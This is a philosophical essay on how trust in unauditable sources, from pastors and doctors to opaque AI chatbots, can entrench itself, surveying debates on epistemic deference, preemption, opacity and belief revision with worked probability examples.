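# Self-reinforcing trust in sources that users cannot audit, from human authorities to opaque AI systems

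## What does it mean for trust in a source to entrench itself?

People take most of what they believe from sources such as doctors, newspapers, reference books and, increasingly, AI systems. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies this dependence and asks when it is reasonable. One of its problems concerns sources that users can neither inspect nor test. A person trusts such a source because it seems to have been right before, and that trust then changes what the person can notice about it. Patients and parishioners faced this problem long before computers existed.

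Trust in a source can reinforce itself when people judge the source by what it taught them. Suppose Anna wants to eat better and starts asking a chatbot how much salt is too much and whether a certain supplement protects the heart. She cannot check the answers, because she has no training in nutrition and any effect of her diet on her heart would take thirty years to show, if it showed at all. After some months, she remembers the answers as things she knows but has forgotten where she learned them. When a friend asks whether the chatbot is any good on food, Anna tests it on questions she thinks she can answer. Its answers nearly all match hers, so she trusts it more than before, even though many of hers came from the chatbot.

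Anna's test can become much less informative when many of her beliefs come from the chatbot. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the chatbot repeats itself faithfully, and it is right 80% of the time. Anna's beliefs from other sources are right 90% of the time, and her errors there are unrelated to the chatbot's. If she tested it only against those outside beliefs, the two would agree on 74% of questions (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%). If nine-tenths of her beliefs came from the chatbot, they would agree on about 97%. If the chatbot were right only 60% of the time, it would agree with her outside beliefs on 58% of questions and with the mixture on about 96%. The chatbot's lower accuracy would therefore reduce agreement by sixteen points when she tests it against outside beliefs, but by less than two when she tests it against the mixture.

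### The terms

A source's reliability in a domain is the share of its answers in that domain that are true. The chatbot may be reliable on vitamins and unreliable on how foods interact with medicines. Anna tried to measure its reliability with her test.

An epistemic authority is a source that a person has reason to regard as much better placed than they are to find the truth in some domain. Philosophers often require more. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which requires the person to be correct in thinking that the source is much better placed and that it is able and prepared to help. This definition is awkward for a study of misplaced trust because it excludes any source that Anna trusts by mistake. Both definitions make authority relative to a person, so a medical student can be an authority for Anna but not for her doctor. Some accounts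 also require an authority to have beliefs, but Lange rejects them because some AI systems already seem to fill the role.

Anna defers when she believes that the supplement is useless because the chatbot says so, and not for reasons of her own. (Whether an authority's word should also push a person's own reasons aside, as the doctrine of preemption holds, is a further dispute.)

A source's track record is its past answers, each counted as right or wrong. Counting them requires an independent check, a way to find out whether an answer was right without relying on the source that gave it. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still check a mechanic's work. If the car would not start before the mechanic's visit and starts afterward, that counts in the mechanic's favor. The example comes from Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, which builds on Alvin Goldman's view that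 a track record is a novice's most promising guide to an expert.

Some fields offer outsiders no such test. Nguyen remarks that an untrained reader cannot tell a good proof in number theory from machine-generated nonsense. Outsiders can sometimes test a field indirectly. They cannot judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a direct nor an indirect test, so that only an expert can recognize another expert. He considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples. He allows that perfect islands may be rare and suggests "cognitive swamp" for fields that come close, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Nutrition is something of a swamp for Anna. Her chatbot's answers can be tested, but only through large trials over many years, and she would have to rely on other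 people to interpret the results.

Auditing a system means examining how it works or performs with access to more than its answers. Anna cannot audit the chatbot, but a team with its training data and error logs might be able to.

### Entrenchment and stubbornness

Trust in a source is entrenched when it has removed or discounted the evidence that could have shown the trust to be misplaced. Anna's trust has removed evidence, because the chatbot's answers have replaced the outside beliefs she could have tested it with, and she has stopped reading the nutrition column that would have given her new ones. Her trust can also lead her to discount evidence, as when her cousin, a dietitian, tells her that one of the answers is wrong, and Anna concludes that her cousin is out of date because the chatbot has passed every test she set it. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* makes a similar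 distinction between communities: in an epistemic bubble other relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident, while an echo chamber actively excludes and discredits them.

A source's authority is self-reinforcing when using the source produces further reasons to trust it, whether or not it is right. Trust in the example's chatbot can become entrenched even if the chatbot is excellent. The problem is that Anna would be in the same position if it were poor.

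This differs from stubbornness, in which a person has contrary evidence but refuses to give it due weight. Anna may be ready to change her mind and may respond sensibly to all the evidence that reaches her. Nguyen argues that people can fall into a similar trap "with no epistemic vice in sight" when their flawed beliefs lead them to choose experts who confirm those flaws. He contrasts this with Jamieson and Cappella's account of conservative American media, in which media leaders deliberately turned listeners against other sources and some listeners preferred reassurance to truth. Anna's loop works through her memory rather than her choice of experts, but she is equally innocent.

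Anna's treatment of her cousin is a harder case. A patient who follows an oncologist and ignores a neighbor is also discounting a dissenter, and rightly, so Anna may be reasonable even though she looks stubborn from outside. That depends on whether the chatbot's record is as good as she thinks, which she is badly placed to find out. Telling her to keep an open mind will do little good, because she needs some evidence that did not come through the chatbot.

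### Entrenchment in belief revision theory

Logicians use "entrench" in a different sense. Belief revision theory studies how a database, or an idealized reasoner, should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, begins with a database that contains four items: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four items must be removed, and logic alone does not determine which.

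Epistemic entrenchment ranks beliefs to determine which ones a reasoner gives up first, starting with the lowest-ranked. The notation φ ≤ ψ means that ψ is at least as entrenched as φ. The ranking must satisfy five postulates. One of them, dominance, requires φ ≤ ψ whenever φ logically entails ψ, because a reasoner who gives up ψ must also give up φ but may be able to give up φ and keep ψ. Another postulate reserves the highest rank for logical truths, so every other belief can in principle be retracted. Gärdenfors and David Makinson proved in 1988 that such a ranking determines exactly which beliefs remain when the reasoner retracts any given one. Under a simpler rule due to Hans Rott, a reasoner who gives up φ keeps exactly those beliefs ψ that rank strictly higher (φ < ψ).

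A belief can rank high in this technical sense and still be well founded, as "Sweden is part of Europe" is. The ranking also applies only once a conflict has come to light. It can describe Anna's quarrel with her cousin, in which "the chatbot is reliable" outranked "my cousin knows her field", but not errors that never produce a conflict because nothing is left to contradict them.

Gärdenfors draws a distinction in belief revision theory that closely fits Anna's case. In a foundations theory, a reasoner should keep track of the justification for each belief, while in a coherence theory, where a belief came from does not matter as long as it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs. Anna's memory works in the second way. If she had kept track of where her beliefs came from, she could have set aside everything she learned from the chatbot before testing it.

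### Opacity

Anna might try to judge the chatbot by how it reaches its answers, but that process is opaque, meaning that a user, or anyone, cannot follow or assess its relevant steps. The standard definition comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to the agent and the time, so the same program can be opaque to Anna today but clear to an engineer, or clear to Anna next year.

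Humphreys was writing about simulations whose computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. He saw a parallel with large scientific teams, in which no single member understands the whole, but thought the opacity had very different sources in the two cases. He wrote that a growing number of sciences now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".

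In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) points out that the definition doesn't settle which elements are relevant or what it means to know one. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. If the relevant elements are large stretches of computation, a scientist may well know how each came out, and the simulation is then not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed revising the definition so that a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and treats opacity as the degree to which humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why a method's outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also argues that opacity comes in degrees. This approach seems better for questions of trust. It would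 help Anna a good deal to know whether the chatbot's answer about salt reflects clinical trials or a phrase that many websites repeat, but she has no use for a list of its multiplications.

Users may be unable to inspect a process for different reasons. Sometimes its owner hides it, a problem that disclosure would solve. A company knows what standing instructions it has given its chatbot, for example, but may choose not to publish them. In a comment on Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a reader who works in operations research complained that changes to a model's training or surrounding software can alter its results over time without warning to users.

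In other cases all the information is available, but the user lacks the skill to follow it, as most people lack the mathematics for relativity theory. Training would help, and so would a specialist who could explain it.

There are also processes that nobody can follow. Schliesser includes today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and it is not obvious that they always could afterwards. He allows that later work may make more of those steps auditable. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that conventional accounts attribute opacity to a person's limitations, such as missing skill or human nature itself, and argues that these do not explain all the opacity of machine learning.

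In every case, Anna sees an answer but not how it was reached. The cases differ for an auditor, who can examine a secret process if given access and can often understand a complex one with the right expertise. If nobody can follow the process, the auditor has to rely at least partly on scoring the answers.

Opacity alone does not entrench trust. Schliesser (2026) observes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that human minds are often opaque to one another in this same sense. The driver cannot see the mechanic's reasoning but does not need to, because the car starts. Anna cannot see the process either, and she has no independent way to check it.

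### Why people cannot simply stop deferring

Anna could look into nutrition for herself, but she could not do the same for everything else she believes. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own beliefs for which he has no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but he could not do it for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

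Hardwig uses a case of two people to explain how such beliefs can still be rational. A, an expert, has good reasons for believing some proposition *p*. B, a layperson, lacks those reasons but has good reason to think that A has them. B's reasons concern A, for instance that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and are not evidence for *p* itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence. Denying this, he argues, leads to the paradox that the more a culture came to know, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

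Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors about an experiment that recorded 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was obtained.

A layperson also can't escape dependence on experts by vetting them. Someone who suspects that their doctor is incompetent would generally need to know what doctors know to find out. They can ask other doctors, but then they have only "extended and refined" their reliance. Hardwig does give laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer, such as signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These signs matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments directly.

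Hardwig's case against general self-reliance is hard to resist, and if he is right, people must defer to others and the open question is how. He writes that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and that each person along it needs good reasons for trusting the next. He assumes that people can generally find someone better informed to point them to the right expert. On his account, Anna's deference goes wrong because her chain is circular, since her reasons for trusting the chatbot are largely beliefs that the chatbot gave her.

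This leads to an objection to deference that does not depend on taking pride in thinking for oneself. When a source is opaque, its record may be the only evidence a user has of its reliability, and the user needs beliefs or observations from elsewhere to check that record. Long deference replaces those beliefs and gives the user a reason to discount people who could provide new ones. Errors can then go unnoticed while the source's record appears to the user to keep improving. Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI systems than with human experts. The objection fails, however, if somebody else has audited the source, because the record is then not the only evidence. It also fails if deference leaves the user able to check the record. For example, a driver can defer to a mechanic for twenty years and still notice when the car will not start.

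## Why would anyone let an authority's word replace their own reasons?

If Hardwig is right that people must defer, they still have to decide what to do with the reasons they already have. Suppose Anna has read two articles recommending the supplement, then asks the chatbot and gets the answer that the supplement is useless. On the total evidence view, she should treat the chatbot's answer as strong evidence and weigh it with the articles. On the preemption view, if the chatbot is an authority for her, she should believe its answer and give the articles no weight.

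Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives the standard statement of preemption: an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and it replaces a person's other reasons on the question instead of being added to them. The person can still remember those other reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's comparison with a red traffic light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She may still be in a hurry and fear a fine, but neither affects her decision.

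### The track record argument

Zagzebski takes her main argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who devised it in the 1980s for practical decisions. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, goes through Raz's example, in which an investor, here called Ben, must decide whether to sell some shares. All he knows about a certain financial expert is that she makes the right decision more often than he does.

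Ben could do what she advises, or he could make up his own mind first and give her view extra weight whenever they disagree, because she knows better. The extra weight will change his mind in some disagreements but not in others. Raz argues that Ben's rate of mistakes falls to hers where he comes round to her view, but stays higher than hers where he still contradicts her. His overall record must therefore be worse than hers, and he can match hers only by following her every time.

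Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and Ben 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 44% of all decisions, made up of 32% where the expert is right and 12% where Ben is. If Ben always follows her, he is right 80% of the time. If he holds out in a quarter of their disagreements, and cannot tell which ones he is right about, he is right 75% of the time. Giving her more weight brings him closer to 80% but never past it. Raz understates how much holding out lowers Ben's accuracy. He writes that Ben makes mistakes at his usual rate when he contradicts the expert, but in this example Ben is right in only 27% of those cases, compared with 60% overall.

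The result depends on Ben being unable to tell when he should disagree. Raz assumes this by stipulating that there is "no other relevant information available", and much of the later dispute is about whether laypeople are in that position.

Zagzebski applies the argument to belief. In her terminology, a person judges conscientiously when they use their faculties as well as they can to get at the truth. She holds that a person is justified in taking a belief on authority if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely than working the matter out themselves to give them a true belief and help them avoid a false one. They are also justified if they conscientiously judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own later reflection.

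Zagzebski thinks that even someone who trusts only their own faculties should accept the condition about truth. She adds the condition about reflection because she holds that people can never step outside their faculties to compare a belief with the facts, so their only ultimate test is whether the belief survives reflection. This second condition also allows for authority in morality and religion, where no outcome is as plain as a car starting. But it is a much weaker safeguard, because an authority can shape the reflection that its teachings have to survive. Lackey charges that it shelters irrational communities for this reason. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, notes that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, as well as people.

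Another reason to let an authority's word replace one's own reasons is that one may weigh the two badly. Lackey, though she rejects preemption, gives the example of a person who knows that they are bad at recognizing sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If this person weighs the colleague's verdict against their own impressions, the sexism that distorted the impressions may also distort the weighing.

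### Guessing the light

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing. Suppose a lamp flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, in no discernible order, and the task is to predict each flash. According to Lackey's account, people tend to match the frequencies and guess green about 75% of the time, whereas rats always choose the more frequent color. A rat that always chooses green is right 75% of the time, while a person who matches the frequencies is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

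The person does worse by trying to predict the red flashes. Nothing indicates which flash will be red, so each guess of red lowers the chance of being right from 75% to 25%. Raz and Zagzebski think that someone who occasionally overrules an authority makes the same mistake, and Zagzebski concludes that people should follow an expert's advice "all of the time".

The comparison assumes, as Raz did, that the person has no useful information of their own. Suppose instead that the lamp hums before half the red flashes and never before a green one. Someone who guesses red after a hum and green otherwise will be right 87.5% of the time and beat the rat. A layperson's own reasons can help in the same way, but only if they add information that the authority's verdict doesn't already include.

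### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann argue that a layperson's reasons usually add nothing the authority hasn't already considered. Their central claim is that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson good reason to think that it results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. If the expert has already weighed that evidence, a layperson who weighs it again counts it twice.

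Suppose a patient initially thinks she has even odds of having a disease. Her family history triples the odds, and a scan divides them by four. Her doctor takes both into account and arrives at odds of three to four, or a probability of about 43%. If the patient then triples those odds again for her family history, she counts it twice and arrives at odds of nine to four, or about 69%.

Constantin and Grundmann treat this as a case of undercutting defeat. A defeater is a reason that removes the support for a belief. A rebutting defeater supports the contrary belief, while an undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is unreliable. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who believes that some widgets are red because they look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that the widgets are under a red light. They may still be red, but Fred can no longer tell from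 their appearance. On this view, an expert's verdict makes a layperson's own evidence unusable in the same way.

Grundmann's argument has two premises. The first is that a layperson who combines an expert's verdict with evidence the expert has already considered will reach a conclusion at least slightly different from the verdict. The second is that a different conclusion will most likely be irrational, because the expert's verdict is the best available guide to what the evidence supports. Popowicz gives an example in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*. If an authority is 78% confident in a claim and a layperson has reasons against it, weighing the two will leave the layperson less confident than the authority, who is the better judge.

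The argument holds only under three conditions, which Grundmann states in terms of what the layperson has reason to believe:

- The layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- They have no reason to think that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field.
- They have no reason to think that the same evidence permits several equally rational answers.

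Grundmann thinks that laypeople's dealings with experts typically meet all three. That is plausible for physics. In his example, a pupil named Sara learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not, and she can safely assume that he knew how simultaneity seems in everyday life. It is less plausible for medicine because, as Popowicz points out, patients experience their symptoms directly and doctors may not have heard about all of them. Anna's chatbot has only the information about her body that she typed in.

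In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) also doubts that experts have generally considered a layperson's reasons. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that he should fly a long route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński complied, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered the calculations or merely preferred a familiar route.

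Jäger also questions whether there is any double counting to avoid. Someone who believes a claim for some reason, and then learns that an expert believes it partly for the same reason, has learned that an expert finds the reason convincing. This seems correct, but it doesn't justify the patient's adjusting for her family history a second time. She may be reassured that the doctor used it, but she can't count it again in full.

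### Replies to the track record argument

Lackey holds that experts are advisers, whose testimony people should always weigh with everything else they know. One of her replies to the track record argument concerns a case from Zagzebski, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide to her health. Lackey answers that the patient could reach this conclusion only by weighing the advice against her background knowledge, and that she therefore doesn't always follow the doctor.

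Grundmann, a defender of preemption, agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. If an authority has removed a reason's weight, that reason cannot count against the authority, just as Fred cannot refute his colleague by looking again and finding that the widgets still look red. Grundmann proposes letting the patient use reasons from outside the expert's field. She could reject the advice because other doctors disagree, it contradicts itself, or it conflicts with another discipline.

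He accepts that laypeople will then have to believe some expert claims that strike them as absurd, and he thinks they should, because impressions of absurdity are unreliable. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 meters longer and raised evenly off the ground, the gap would be 12 ÷ 2π, or about 1.9 meters, though most people expect almost none.

Lackey also replies that even if people should always side with an authority, the argument does not show that they should discard their own reasons. They would be right just as often if they kept those reasons but gave the authority's word enough weight to always outweigh them.

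This reply seems right, and Ben's case shows that keeping his reasons can even benefit him. Given the figures above, he should always side with the expert, but with more confidence when they agree, since she is right in about 86% of those cases and 73% of the cases where they disagree. If he ignored his own opinion, he would be 80% confident in her every time, which is too confident when they disagree.

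Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, uses a similar effect to raise a new objection to preemption. In the example, a patient, Fiona, sees a physician and a medical intern who is not yet an expert. Both independently examine the same test results and conclude she has condition A. Leonard thinks Fiona should be slightly more confident than if she had seen only the physician. The preemption view implies she should not be, because the physician's word replaces the intern's. If the physician is right 90% of the time and the intern 80%, with unrelated errors and only two possible conditions, their agreement raises the probability from 90% to about 97%.

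Physicians sometimes misread results, and the intern's agreement is evidence that this one did not. A preemptionist could reply that the physician had already taken into account everything the intern saw. But the agreement would add nothing only if the physician's verdict reflected everything behind the intern's, without any mistakes. Constantin and Grundmann's argument is strongest in that situation, but a patient will seldom know that she is in it.

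Keren defends preemption but thinks that Zagzebski's argument for it fails, because someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgment, an option that Raz's investor lacks. Ben must either sell or keep his shares, and if he makes no decision he keeps them. If Ben suspended judgment whenever he and the expert disagreed, he would hold false beliefs on 8% of questions instead of 20%, but true beliefs on only 48% instead of 80%. For every 100 questions, he would give up 32 true beliefs to avoid 12 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a true one is good, which may well be the case when the question is about mixing medicines.

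Keren instead bases his support for preemption on what trust involves. Parents who install cameras throughout the house to watch a babysitter do not trust the babysitter, and he thinks that someone who insists on weighing all the evidence as a precaution likewise does not trust the speaker. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a person can trust a speaker to some extent and still take some precautions.

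### Deferring except when certain

Lackey's remaining reply is that people could do better than an authority by following it except when they are certain it is wrong. She offers two variants, one making an exception when they know the authority is wrong and the other when its claim is highly doubtful. Each policy requires people to keep considering their own reasons.

Whether the policy works depends on how often people are right when they feel certain. Suppose an authority is right 80% of the time, and a layperson defers to it except on the 5% of questions where she feels certain of her own answer. If her certain answers are right 99% of the time, her score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 81%. If they are right only 70% of the time, her score is 79.5%, slightly worse than the 80% she would get by always deferring.

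Even if she were always right when certain, she would gain only one percentage point. To break even, she must be right as often as the authority is on those same questions, which may be much more than 80% of the time. People often feel certain about easy questions, and experts seldom get these wrong. If the authority were right on 99.5% of them, a layperson who was right on 99% would do slightly worse by trusting her own certainty. On other questions people are certain but wrong, as with the rope.

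Applying the exception to whatever seems highly doubtful would affect the layperson's score more, because the exception would come up more often. If she overruled the authority on 20% of questions and was right on 70% of those, her score would fall to 78%. Making an exception only for what she knows could never lower her score, since nobody can know something false. But mistaken certainty feels like knowledge, so in practice she would make an exception for whatever she felt certain about.

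Lackey is therefore right that full deference is not always the best policy, but she needs a further premise to show that her own policy is better. A preemptionist can also object that someone who reliably spots an authority's mistakes on certain questions is the better judge of those questions, so the authority has no authority over that person on them. This reply saves the principle, but it requires the layperson to know on which questions the authority is the better judge.

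### What the argument presupposes

Raz first supposes that he can "identify a range of cases" in which he is wrong more often than the authority. If he can, and if he has no useful information about which of the authority's answers are wrong, the arithmetic is sound and he should side with it every time. He does not explain in this argument how he identified those cases. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz's theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and criticizes the theory on that point. Leonard includes a similar requirement in his definition of an authority.

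Knowing that a source is more reliable than oneself is also not enough to justify deferring to it. Jäger remarks that nobody would normally treat a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he is very likely to be wrong about something and that a student, Sue, is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would improve his record by adopting her opinions, but he would not be justified in holding them. Zagzebski concedes that her condition about truth is not sufficient in such cases.

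If the person is mistaken about the adviser's record, deferring completely can do worse than sometimes holding out. Suppose Anna's own judgment is right 60% of the time, and she believes the chatbot is right 80% of the time when it is right only 50% of the time. If she defers completely, she scores 50%. If she held out in a quarter of their disagreements, as Ben did, she would score 52.5%. Holding out that often would raise her score by two and a half points, though it lowers Ben's by five because his adviser is good.

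Anna therefore needs to know the chatbot's record before she can use Raz's argument, and whether she can establish that record without relying on the chatbot is a separate problem. Weighing has a small practical advantage here, because Ben forms his own opinion before he hears the expert's and can later check their disagreements against how the shares performed. Preemption allows Anna to make the same comparison, but it gives her no reason to form the opinions she would need for it.

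## How can deference keep a person loyal to a bad authority?

The arithmetic favors complete deference only if the authority is the better judge. It doesn't protect someone who has chosen a bad authority, and Lackey argues that preemption can also keep that person from discovering the mistake. Her examples are members of insular groups, such as cults and white supremacist communities.

Suppose Ruth grew up in a small congregation that runs its own school, and she honestly asks herself whether the pastor deserves her trust on moral questions. On Zagzebski's account, she may defer to him if she conscientiously judges that beliefs she takes from him will survive her later reflection better than beliefs she works out alone. His beliefs probably will survive better, because Ruth learned from him what counts as a virtue, which people are sincere and what a good argument looks like, and she will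 use those standards to assess his teachings. Lackey observes that the more insular a group is, the more likely its beliefs are to pass this test.

Ruth can do her conscientious best and still end up far from the truth. Zagzebski's alternative condition, that deferring is more likely to give Ruth true beliefs, does not help much, because Ruth has to judge that too, and she will think the pastor is right whenever what he says matches what he has already taught her.

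Other preemptionists can drop Zagzebski's condition about reflection. Grundmann defines an expert as someone who is in fact more reliable than the layperson in the field. But laypeople still have to identify the expert, and Grundmann lets them rely on fallible reasons. Ruth has plenty of those, since everyone she knows vouches for the pastor. A group can give its members reasons to trust its teachers as easily as it can give them standards, so the core of Lackey's objection also applies to Grundmann's version.

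### Withdrawing trust

Lackey next imagines that the pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. Ruth has known many good women and some bad men, but on the preemption view, his word replaces that evidence. Lackey concludes that preemption would make it rational for Ruth to believe him.

Zagzebski answers that the judgment that someone is an authority "can be withdrawn", as with the doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that many people never withdraw it. If the other members' beliefs have shaped Ruth's thinking, an appalling claim may not make her doubt the pastor, and Zagzebski then has to grant that Ruth believes the claim rationally.

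Grundmann thinks that Ruth would have no right to withdraw her trust merely because the claim appalled her. He points out that a preempted reason has no weight, and argues that Zagzebski's answer confuses preempted reasons with outweighed ones. An outweighed reason still counts, so ten small doubts may together defeat a verdict that would easily outweigh any one of them. Preempted reasons cannot add up like this, so if the pastor's word preempts Ruth's experience of good women, meeting a hundred more gives her no reason to doubt it. Grundmann seems right, so Zagzebski cannot keep both full preemption and Ruth's right to withdraw her trust over an appalling claim.

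Lackey also doubts that the claim could strike Ruth as outrageous at all, since it is outrageous only in light of the evidence she has set aside. Grundmann answers this well by pointing out that preemption limits which reasons people may use but does not erase the others from their minds. Ruth can still have a strong impression that the pastor is wrong, just as someone who knows that a drawing is an optical illusion still sees its straight lines as bent.

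Zagzebski holds that an authority's word gives a person a first-person reason, one that figures in their own deliberation, and that such reasons do not combine with evidence. Lackey infers that no later evidence could count against a belief Ruth holds on authority. She thinks such a belief is rational only if it is open to defeat, so she concludes that beliefs held in this way are not rational.

This objection works against Zagzebski but not against Constantin and Grundmann, whose limited version lets laypeople use any evidence they have reason to think the authority lacks. If Ruth sees something next year that the pastor clearly never considered, she may use it.

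Finally, Lackey argues that people who do reject an authority are likely to suffer "epistemic catastrophe". For years Ruth has not needed to look for other evidence, listen to opponents or think through what the pastor told her. When she stops trusting him, she has little to replace his teachings with, and Lackey adds that she may feel completely lost. This prospect gives members a motive to stay, which grows stronger the longer they have deferred.

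Grundmann's version could reduce the problem, because it lets laypeople pursue understanding after they have deferred, practicing the reasoning as an exercise while they still believe the expert. He says they have become experts themselves if their reasoning regularly leads them to what the expert has already told them. Students do learn from good teachers in this way. Under a bad teacher, however, Ruth would seem to qualify as an expert once she could reliably reproduce his errors, and she would take her success as further evidence that he was right.

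### Reasons from outside the field

Grundmann would let laypeople answer outrageous claims with reasons from outside the expert's field: other people's opinions, logic and other disciplines. He distinguishes fields by their methods. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but once the comet appears in the night sky, the layperson can see it just as well. Likewise, a doctor cannot overrule a patient who feels pain, because only the patient knows about the pain by introspection.

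A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has never heard of anyone taking so many, which suggests that most doctors would disagree with the prescription. A television viewer can use elementary physics to dismiss a forecast that it will rain potatoes.

The opinions of other laypeople can sometimes outweigh an expert's. Grundmann imagines 1,000 people, each right slightly more than half the time, who do a calculation independently and all get the same answer. Their shared answer outweighs that of an expert who is right 90% of the time. If there are only two possible answers and each person is right 51% of the time, 55 people who all agree are enough.

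Grundmann considers eight outrageous claims and concludes that a layperson can reject six of them without using any reasons from the expert's field. The exceptions are the doctor's prescription and the pastor's claim about women in a community with no access to outside opinion. He accepts that people in such a community should believe the pastor, and that following the doctor's prescription could be rational. A patient might need a second opinion first if a life is at stake, but he points out that this would apply equally to an unsurprising prescription.

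Ruth is in roughly this position. She has either never heard of other moral teachers or learned to distrust them. The other members all agree with the pastor, but if they merely repeat him, their agreement adds no evidence. Nguyen compares such followers to extra copies of the same newspaper, which don't make its headline any more likely to be true. Fifty-five independent people could outweigh an expert, but Ruth may not realize that the pastor's followers aren't independent.

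Ruth's school taught her the other disciplines, so they may not help her either. Logic is harder for the pastor to control. If he also teaches that God made all souls equally good, she can notice the contradiction. But a careful teacher can teach a false doctrine without contradicting himself.

Grundmann allows that weak evidence of someone's expertise, such as second-hand reports, may only partly preempt a layperson's own reasons. That could help Ruth, whose evidence about the pastor comes largely from other members. But she would have to recognize that this evidence is weak, and it looks to her like unanimous support.

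His answer therefore works best in an open society, where laypeople can see what many experts think. For isolated communities, he says that rational belief is fallible and sometimes misleading. This may be a fair answer to whether Ruth is to blame, but she still has no way to discover her mistake.

Rejecting whatever sounds outrageous would not solve the problem either. True claims can sound absurd, as with the rope around the equator, and what sounds absurd depends on the listener. Grundmann notes that medical scientists may find it outrageous to claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, while opponents of vaccination may not. Ruth grew up with the pastor's teachings, so she is more likely to be shocked by a visitor who says that women are men's equals than by the pastor. This also weakens Lackey's proposal that people should follow an authority unless its claims seem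 highly doubtful, because a bad authority can influence what its followers find doubtful.

### Warning followers about the critics

An authority can let its followers hear critics and still keep their loyalty by telling them beforehand what the critics will say. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this tactic "evidential preemption", which is distinct from the preemption view despite its name. The speaker makes a claim and warns that others will try to persuade the listener otherwise. In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby argues that whenever it is rational to accept the claim, it is also rational to accept the warning, so the critics' words lose their force as evidence.

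*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) describes two arguments Begby gives for this thesis. The first is that trusting a speaker's claim normally involves trusting the speaker's assessment of all the relevant evidence, so someone who accepts the claim cannot reject the implied assurance that the critics' arguments fail. The second is that unexpected evidence tends to change a rational person's mind more than expected evidence does, and the warning leads the person to expect the critics' testimony.

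Suppose the pastor tells Ruth that prayer cures a certain illness, and she is 80% confident that he is right. She thinks doctors are three times as likely to deny this if prayer does not work as if it does. If she heard them deny it, her confidence would fall to about 57%, as her odds went from 4:1 to 4:3. But suppose the pastor has convinced her that doctors will deny that prayer works whether or not it does, because they want patients' money. She then has no reason to treat their denial as evidence, and she stays at 80%.

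Butzer replies that the warning is evidence against the speaker. If a stranger says it is 2 PM but other people may say 4 PM, the listener should become less confident that it is 2 PM. In the same way, Ruth's confidence should drop to about 57% as soon as the pastor tells her that doctors disagree. She need not change her mind again when she hears the doctors, but only because she has already taken their opinion into account.

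Butzer accepts that people may sometimes disregard critics after a warning. Suppose a professor of constitutional law warns a listener that others will defend a certain Supreme Court decision. The listener may later discount television pundits' defense of it, but could have done so without the warning, because the professor knows more than they do. If an equally eminent professor defends the decision, the warning does not justify ignoring that defense.

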